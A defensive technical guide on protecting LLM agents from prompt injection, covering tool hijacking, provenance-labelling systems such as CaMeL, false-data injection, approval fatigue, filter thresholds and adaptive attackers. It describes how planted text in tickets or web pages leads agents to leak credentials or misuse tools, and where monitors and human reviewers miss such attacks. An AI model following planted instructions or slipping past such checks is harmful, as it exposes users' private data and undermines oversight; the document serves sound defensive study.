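Lee and colleagues treat hijacking as an access-control problem. Their defence records which source registered each tool and refuses any later tool with the same name from a different source. As described, this rule should favour an attacker who registers the name first, so the 0% in the second row suggests that the test system also had a record of which source was legitimate. A builder should specify each tool's legitimate source in advance.

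The defence intercepts every call to an outside company's tool and limits which argument fields the tool can receive. The agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. A builder can therefore prevent a data leak even when the model has been misled.

The two hijacking attacks worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they still worked 94% and 100% of the time on newer models. Even a more careful model can't choose the legitimate tool if the attacker has removed it from the list. The misleading description's success rate fell more, from 74% to 59%.

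The perfect defence results come from four scenarios, and the researchers built the defences to stop their own attacks. They ran the defences in a test proxy, so the overhead in a real browser is unknown.

*A2M* (2026) found the same separation with more general rules, which treated results from outside tools as untrusted and sensitive local files as confidential, and checked each call accordingly. An agent running GLM-4.6 still called the malicious tool more than 80% of the time, but the three kinds of attack succeeded only 11.1% to 22.9% of the time.

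### Keeping three capabilities apart

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, the attacker has either nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to collect the data.

In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity. Instructions planted in a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browser.

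Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) makes this a design rule by limiting an agent to two of the three capabilities in one session unless a person supervises it. Meta's version of the third capability also includes changing state, so the rule covers harm without a leak, such as an unjustified refund.

The support assistant has all three capabilities. It reads tickets that anyone can write, looks up private orders and sends mail. A gateway could enforce the rule against leaks like this:

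```python
LABELS = {"read_ticket": {"untrusted"},
          "query_orders": {"private"}}

def permitted(tool, seen):
    sends_data = tool in {"send_email"}
    return not (sends_data and {"private", "untrusted"} <= seen)

def after_call(tool, seen):
    return seen | LABELS.get(tool, set())
```

Here `seen` records what kinds of data have entered the model's context. This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so ordinary code can enforce it. It stops (c), but it also stops every normal reply that uses order data. To keep the assistant useful, the shop has to split the job:

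1. One session reads the ticket and has no access to orders or mail. It returns a category from a fixed list, such as "delivery status".
2. Ordinary code takes the customer number from the ticketing system and passes it on with the category.
3. A separate session looks up the orders and writes to the address on file. It never reads the ticket.

The planted text in (c) can now change only the category, so at worst the customer gets an irrelevant email about their own order, but an employee has to handle any ticket that doesn't fit a category. Letting the first session pass on a written summary would be more flexible, but the summary could include the planted instruction.

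Saved notes can reconnect sessions in the same way. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores details from a malicious invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The stored details must therefore keep their "untrusted" label.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets one task use all three capabilities but controls how values move between them. It relies on provenance, the record of where each value came from. As Girrens and Wang describe it, CaMeL divides the work between two models and ordinary code:

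1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never reads what the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. If the program needs something from free text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools and can't change the program.
4. Each value carries a label recording its source and who may receive it.
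5. Before each call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the policy for that tool.

For the employee's request to answer the customer on the open ticket, the program might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(open_ticket)
orders = query_orders(ticket.customer_id)
question = quarantined_model("What is the customer asking?", ticket.body)
reply = quarantined_model("Draft an answer", question, orders)
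send_email(to=ticket.account_email, body=reply)
```

The shop's systems supply `customer_id` and `account_email`, while the customer writes `body`. The labels would then be:

| Value | Source | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket.customer_id`, `ticket.account_email` | Shop's records | Staff and this customer |
| `ticket.body`, `question` | Customer | Staff and this customer |
| `orders` | Shop's records | Staff and this customer |
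| `reply` | Customer and shop's records | Staff and this customer |

Under CaMeL, the model that reads the planted text in (c) can't call a tool, and the text can't add a step to the program. The customer number and the email address come from the shop's records.

Now suppose the employee had asked for a reply to the address given in the ticket. The program would take the address from `ticket.body` as requested, and the fixed plan alone would not stop the email from going to the attacker. If the policy check allows `send_email` to use only addresses that come from the shop's records or the employee, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the employee to approve it. It would do the same for a genuine customer's new address.

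The interpreter therefore has the source information that distinguished the two versions in Ray's paired-source experiment, and it doesn't need a model to interpret that information.

### The cost in ordinary work

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. With the model o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded.

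Later results are less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran CaMeL with newer models while testing their own competing system:

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, no defence | With CaMeL | Utility, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 35.1% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% |
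| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% | 0% | 63.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 5.5% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 0% | 74.8% | 0% |

The attack rates are for the most successful group of attacks, so they aren't comparable with the averages in other studies. Some of the successful attacks may have changed only the agent's reply to the user, which CaMeL isn't designed to prevent.

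CaMeL completed almost no tasks on AgentDyn. It writes its plan before reading the data, so the plan can't include the legitimate third-party instructions in AgentDyn's tool results. The researchers also had to adapt CaMeL to this benchmark, which may have caused some of the failures.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, shows how much of the cost comes from the labels. Like CaMeL, it writes the whole plan first, but it checks every flow of data before any tool runs. Each value has a confidentiality level and a trust level. A value may go into a tool only if:

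```text
confidentiality of value <= highest level the tool may receive
trust of value           >= lowest level the tool accepts
```

A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, even if a well-behaved model wrote it.

With GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, SPA's fixed plan alone gave 53.0% benign utility and let through 4 of 949 attacks. Adding the label checks stopped those four but reduced benign utility to 29.0%. The checks rejected about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang regard this conflict as inherent in strict checking, since many legitimate jobs consist of acting on outside information.

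PACE tries to avoid the problem by also asking whether the user's request authorises the particular effect of a call. Its researchers tested the parts separately on 60 AgentDyn cases with Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks in use | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Block sensitive calls that untrusted data may have influenced | 0% | 0% |
| Check each effect against the user's request | 1.7% | 36.7% |
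| Complete system | 0% | 33.3% |

Blocking every sensitive call that untrusted data might have influenced stopped all the attacks, but it also stopped all the ordinary work. Checking authority was much more useful, though the complete system still lost half of the tasks. Li and colleagues report a loss of less than three percentage points on the full benchmark, so it is uncertain how much ordinary work the system would stop in practice.

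An authority check also can't stop an attacker's call that the user's request already permits. In 375 of AgentDojo's 629 combinations of user task and attack, the attacker's calls went beyond what the user's request permitted. In the other 254 (40%), only the remaining checks could have stopped them.

### Lighter versions of the same idea

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fixed plan but doesn't label values. The system draws up a graph of tool calls before reading any outside data. It fills in missing arguments as results arrive and may add calls later, but only to read-only tools.

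Planted text may still ask for a tool already in the plan, but with different arguments. For example, a ticket might ask for an email to the attacker when the plan contains an email to the customer. IPIGuard has the model propose the extra email as a separate call, then returns a fake confirmation without sending it, and the model goes back to the customer's email. On the strongest attack, this reduced attack success from 4.8% to 0.6%, but it isn't guaranteed to work because it depends on the model's behaviour.

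IPIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 13.16% to 0.69% across four kinds of attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Benign utility fell only slightly, from 68.04% to 67.01%, but tasks took about twice as long. This trade-off is much better than CaMeL's, but it was measured on an older model and on AgentDojo, which is easier than AgentDyn.

IPIGuard also restricts jobs such as reading a to-do list and paying the bills on it. An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't give such instructions, which is reasonable advice but rules out some of the work people want agents to do. They also assume that read-only calls are safe, which is riskier. They consider a visit to an attacker's website harmless, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out inside a web address.

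*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. The system turns the record of the agent's steps into a graph of which data influenced which call, then checks the graph against security rules before each tool runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues report 3% attack success on AgentDojo and a utility loss of about 1%. The system has to infer some of these influences, and it assumes that tools describe their output accurately.

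A gateway can't fully track provenance because it receives only the messages to and from tools. Narisetty and colleagues note that it can't observe how a model turned untrusted text into an argument. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) makes a related point about paraphrases and translations, which may share no words with their source. The gateway can instead treat everything the model writes after reading a ticket as untrusted, as the `seen` rule above does. This is safe but blocks far more calls.

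### False data in a permitted field

A fixed plan controls which calls the agent makes, but an attacker may only need to change a value inside one of them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GPT-5.2. The attacks placed text in a field outsiders can write to, such as an email's body, so that the model mistook it for trusted data, such as the sender's name. The agent then carried out the user's task with the attacker's value.

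On AgentDojo, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time without added defence, while false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. A model that has learned to ignore planted instructions may therefore still be easy to deceive with false data.

| Defence | Attack success with false data | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable suffixes on trusted field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
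| Progent's permission rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Without its policies, CaMeL let through 25.0% of these attacks, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values and the program used them. Its normal policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%. Choi and colleagues found a bug that dropped the labels whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. Strict tracking, which also follows values that affect the program's decisions, stopped every attack but also stopped more than half of the ordinary tasks.

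Correct labels don't prevent every harm. If the plan requires choosing among items that outsiders wrote, an attacker can make their own item look like the right one. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found such attacks in tests of its own defence, for example when an agent had to select a code repository. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a similar attack that steers the agent into the wrong branch of an approved plan. Policies are also hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on the page.

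The CaMeL paper also doesn't claim that the system prevents misleading summaries, because they involve no tool call. In (c), the planted text could still make the reply to the customer false or rude. And if the employee pastes part of the ticket into the request, the system will label the attacker's words as trusted.

### When a person has to approve

Many of these systems ask a person when a rule is too strict for the task. This works only if the person can recognise a bad call from the prompt, and the prompts that Choi and colleagues examined often made that difficult. Claude in Chrome asked users to confirm a click without saying which element it would click or why. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI showed the command they wanted to run, but justified it with reasoning based on the attacker's false data.

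A model that screens calls for the reviewer may not help much. Choi and colleagues tested one such model, AlignmentCheck, which allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks and sent the other 14 to a person. It flagged the false data as the problem in only one of those 14. In the other 13 it gave an unrelated reason, which could lead a careful reviewer to check the wrong thing and approve the call.

It is less clear how well people review these prompts. Anthropic's 97% approval rate, discussed earlier, doesn't show how many harmful calls people would catch. Narisetty and colleagues expect frequent requests to cause approval fatigue, but they didn't measure it. Lee and colleagues didn't run a user study either, and they leave open whether people would notice a misleading tool when the task appears to finish normally. In their tests, agents completed 81% to 85% of tasks under the framing attacks,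 so users would often have had no obvious reason to check.

The number of approval prompts matters too. If SPA required approval each time its label checks rejected a plan, it would interrupt the user in about half of all runs. A shop could require approval only in a few cases, such as an email to an address that isn't on the customer's account.

The checkpoint should write the prompt from its own records, because a misled model may describe the call wrongly. For the email in (c), the prompt could read: "Send the orders of customer C-2208 to an address found only in the ticket text. The open ticket belongs to customer C-1042." An employee could then spot the mismatch without detecting the planted instruction.

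## Testing the checkpoint and setting its thresholds

Published error rates come from other people's traffic, so a builder has to test a checkpoint on the system it will protect. The tests below are in order because a failure in an early one can make the later results meaningless:

1. Try a harmless call on every route from the agent to each resource, and confirm that the checkpoint receives it.
2. Replay ordinary traffic and count the false blocks.
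3. Run a fixed set of attacks and work out the miss rate for each class.
4. Let an attacker revise the attacks in response to the defence.
5. Rerun the live agent with blocking switched on, and measure both attack success and completed tasks.

### Coverage and ordinary traffic

The first test should use people's real settings, since users often exempt some tool calls from checking. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, but another checkpoint may not.

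For the second test, a builder can run the checkpoint in shadow mode, where it makes decisions on live traffic but doesn't enforce them. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this with a filter for its customer-facing agents. The filter checks users' messages and the agents' final replies, not the tool calls in between, but the same procedure would work for a gateway.

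Pal and colleagues warn against treating a block rate as an error rate. If a filter in shadow mode would block 3% of tool results, some of those may be real attacks, and the other 97% may include attacks it missed. To find out, Uber has a stronger model judge a sample of interactions without access to the filter's decisions. An independent review then resolves the disagreements and checks some of the agreements. The examples that prompted a rule change can't also be used to test it, and variants of one attack have to stay together, either in the examples used to change the rules or in those used to test them.

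The sample needs to be fairly large, because a filter that blocks none of 300 legitimate items could still have a false-block rate of about 1%.

A detection rate means little unless the rules are also tested on harmless runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline replay in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

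### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that the shop's agents receive 200,000 tool results a day, of which 20 contain planted instructions. The filter has a 1% false-block rate and a 5% miss rate:

```text
false alarms = 0.01 x 199,980 = about 2,000
true alarms  = 0.95 x 20      = 19
true share   = 19 / 2,019     = about 0.9%
```

A reviewer would have to read about 106 alarms to find one attack. Catching every attack instead of 19 in 20 would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Axelsson made the same argument about conventional intrusion detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance.

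People also become less attentive as they review more requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the study is still much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate mentioned earlier. A builder whose checkpoint refers calls to employees can test those employees the same way, as long as approving the fake command does nothing.

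A slower second check on flagged items can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's auto mode works this way, and the error rates given earlier are for both stages together. Adding the second stage cut the share of real tool calls wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate for actions that went beyond the user's wishes from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage can only release what the first has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first missed.

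### Fixed attacks and faulty benchmarks

An overall miss rate can hide a category of requests that the filter mostly misses. Pal and colleagues tested a version of their filter that had only a list of forbidden requests. It caught 87.2% of openly hostile messages but only 14.5% of harmless-looking requests outside the agent's job.

The test set for the support assistant should include attack strings, calls outside the assistant's role, poisoned tool descriptions and instructions planted in tickets. It should also include false data in the correct format and emails that the rules permit but that go to the wrong person.

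Public benchmarks can supply many of these attacks, but some have serious faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. It then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. This design accounted for most of the measured attack success, which fell from 73.58% to 9.25% when the researchers let an undefended GPT-4o choose from the full set of tools, including the attacker's.

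The same benchmark returns fixed replies whatever arguments the agent sends. It measures utility by which tools the agent calls, so an agent can get a perfect score by calling every tool at every step.

In AgentDojo, the planted text sometimes replaced information that the task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent couldn't finish the task even if it ignored the attack. Some of the scoring was also too strict. In one task, the agent had to send a summary to a colleague, and it failed if the colleague's inbox gained more than one message. Fixing both problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. These flaws matter when comparing defences, because no defence can help an agent finish an impossible task.

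A builder can check for this fault by replacing each planted instruction with harmless filler of the same length. If the agent usually completes the original task but never the version with filler, the test is probably broken.

### Choosing a threshold

Many filters give each item a risk score, and the builder has to decide which scores to block. Ray tested a standard method that sets the threshold from the scores of known attacks:

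```python
def choose_threshold(attack_scores, miss_target):
    k = int((len(attack_scores) + 1) * miss_target)
    if k == 0:
        return float("-inf")      # block everything
    return sorted(attack_scores)[k - 1]
```

The filter blocks anything that scores at or above the threshold. If future attacks are like the known ones, the expected miss rate will be no higher than the target.

Ray applied this method to 23 models, using 97 ordinary requests and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge and a 10% miss target, the method blocked 78% of the legitimate items. With a 5% target, it blocked everything for all 23 models.

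The small number of attacks explains much of this. Ray used half of them, 17 or 18, to set the threshold. With a 10% target, `k` is 1, so the threshold is the score of the least suspicious attack, and one innocently worded attack can determine the whole result. With a 5% target, `k` is 0 and the checkpoint blocks everything. To avoid that at 5%, a builder needs at least 19 attack examples, and far more for a stable threshold.

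More examples can't fix a judge that gives attacks and ordinary requests similar scores. The judges in this test read only a short instruction, without the source information that helped the 7B model in Ray's paired-source experiment, so the 78% result doesn't predict how a gateway with better context would perform.

The method also offers no protection against an attacker who studies the filter, since the new attacks won't be like the old ones.

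### Attackers who try again

Suppose that a filter misses 5% of planted texts and an attacker sends ten different ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

```text
1 - 0.95^10 = 0.40, or about 40%
```

The formula gives the chance of getting past the filter, not the attack success rate, and it makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used the same formula as a baseline for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's own safeguards. In early tests, an attacker that learned from up to ten attempts did no better than the formula predicted for ten independent attempts.

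The formula was much less accurate for the agents in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 browser tasks. The prediction column below applies the formula to the success rate of the original attack:

| Agent model | Original attack | Predicted after 64 independent attempts | Measured with up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
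| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original attacks best of the seven models tested, but Sonnet 5 was much harder to break with repeated attempts. The formula underestimated the attacker's success against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, because the attacker improved, and overestimated it against Sonnet 5, probably because every attempt failed on some tasks. A builder therefore can't calculate how often a persistent attack will succeed from the success rate of a single attempt.

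Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only had to change the model's answer, but 7.90% when they had to change something in an application. A tool-call checkpoint is more likely to stop the second kind, so tests need to report the two rates separately.

The result also depends on how strong the attacker is, so a vendor could get a perfect score by testing with a weak one. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy withstood 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios and all 320 in 66. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios.

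Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, and the attacker only had to trigger an unrelated, usually harmless tool call. A model may be less likely to follow a request to steal data, so these figures don't show how often a protected product would leak data.

Some tests described as adaptive are much weaker. *SIEVE* (2025) gave an attacker model full details of the defence but only one chance to rewrite each attack. Attack success rose from 5.94% to 7.5%, but this is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who keeps trying.

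Anthropic reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. The testing company had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the systems under test. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the true success rate for scenarios of this kind could still be about 4%.

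A low attack success rate can also mean many successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts, or 8,648, succeeded.

### Rerunning the live agent

In the last test, the agent does its work while the checkpoint blocks calls. Ray ran a 7B agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate (a filter that can block each call), and again with each of two gates:

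| Gate | Calls blocked | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The 3B gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. The damage was clearest on the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The 3B gate blocked 85% of calls there and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate had little effect on task completion, but the drop in successful attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

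Ray then reran 389 episodes and compared each one with and without the 3B gate. In 34 episodes the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. Ray's explanation for those 5 is that a blocked call can lead the agent to take different steps, which may expose it to another attack.

Five episodes are weak evidence for this, because the agent's behaviour also varied between runs. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these tasks in the first run and 38 in the second. A builder should run the ungated agent twice to measure how many outcomes change by chance.

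The argument doesn't depend on those five cases. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a filter can give their calls identical scores. But when the filter blocks a bad call, one agent may stop while the other tries another bad call. Recordings made without blocking are the same for both agents, so no analysis of them can show which agent is safer behind the filter.

Live tests also showed a difference between two versions of Zheng and colleagues' StepGuard model, whose overall accuracy on recorded examples was nearly the same, at 81.5% and 82.2%. A live agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks with the second version and 85.3% with the first. On AgentDyn, it completed 66.7% and 60.0%. The second version was somewhat better at recognising safe actions, but this barely showed in the overall accuracy.

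*AgentGuard* (2026) tested Claude Code on tasks that included adversarial steps, with and without a guard. With the guard, abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7% of runs, but completion of the benign work also fell, from 49.0% to 42.0%.

In the live test, the agent should also learn of a refusal in the same way as in the finished system. In Anthropic's auto mode, the agent learns why a call was refused and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. A false block then often leads to only one retry, whereas ending the task at the first refusal would lose far more work.

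### Running costs

Simple pattern checks add almost no delay. MCP Guardian's added about four milliseconds per call. A small model can also be quick if it only outputs yes or no. In Pal and colleagues' system, 90% of checks took no more than about 61 milliseconds on a single accelerator handling up to 50 checks a second. About 93% of each prompt is the same every time, so the system processes that part once and reuses the result.

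The shop's 200,000 daily tool results average only 2.3 a second. But tool results can be much longer than chat messages, and 2.1% of Uber's production prompts already exceed the filter's length limit. The builder has to decide whether to block oversized results or let them through unchecked, and letting them through will benefit attackers.

A model that reasons about each flagged call takes much more time and many more tokens. The one in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) used about 2,100 input tokens per decision and took a median of 3.6 seconds. It examined 26.5% of harmless calls. At that rate, a twenty-call task would need about five checks, adding roughly 19 seconds and 11,000 tokens. The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks blocked from 32.9% to 26.3% and left attack success at 4.1%.

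Uber logs each decision with the agent, the policy version and the delay, but keeps raw messages out of its routine metrics. It redacts or minimises the samples it keeps for debugging, and deletes them after a set period. The NSA, as described earlier, advises logging the exact parameters of every tool call. An organisation that wants to follow both practices needs a separate store for the full records, with tighter access.

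Rules also need regular maintenance. At Uber, a person reviews every new policy, which then runs in shadow mode and on limited traffic before it fully replaces the old one. In tests, one revision of the list of allowed requests raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.9%. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised the false-block rate from 3.6% to 8.2%.

A change that helps a checkpoint catch more of the attacks it used to miss can also make it miss some it used to catch. After Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic revised it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The builder should therefore rerun the old attacks after every change.

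Nobody seems to have published alert counts from a deployed MCP gateway. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production, but these figures don't cover tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that guards tools and inspects prompts. Gusto's only published figure is for auto mode, which refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

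Anthropic treats that 10% as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false blocks alone could produce it. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 checked calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal even if every call were harmless. Without labels for the refused calls, we can't tell how many were false blocks.

### Questions for a vendor

A vendor who claims to detect, say, 99% of attacks should be able to answer these questions:

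- What was the false-block rate at the threshold that gave this detection rate, and whose traffic did you measure it on?
- How many alarms a day would that mean at our volume, and how many of them would be real?
- What is the miss rate for each class of attack, including false data and permitted calls with the wrong recipient?
- How many attack examples did you use, and did you also use any of them to train or tune the product?
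- In your adaptive test, how many attempts did the attacker have, which model ran the attack, and what did it know about the defence?
- Which agent model did you protect, and how often did the same attacks succeed without your product?
- How many ordinary tasks did a live agent complete with blocking on and off, and did any attacks succeed only with it on?
- If you used a public benchmark, which version was it, and could the agent still complete every task once the attack was in place?
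- Which routes to our tools does the product not cover?
- What happens to a message that is too long to scan, or that arrives while your service is down?
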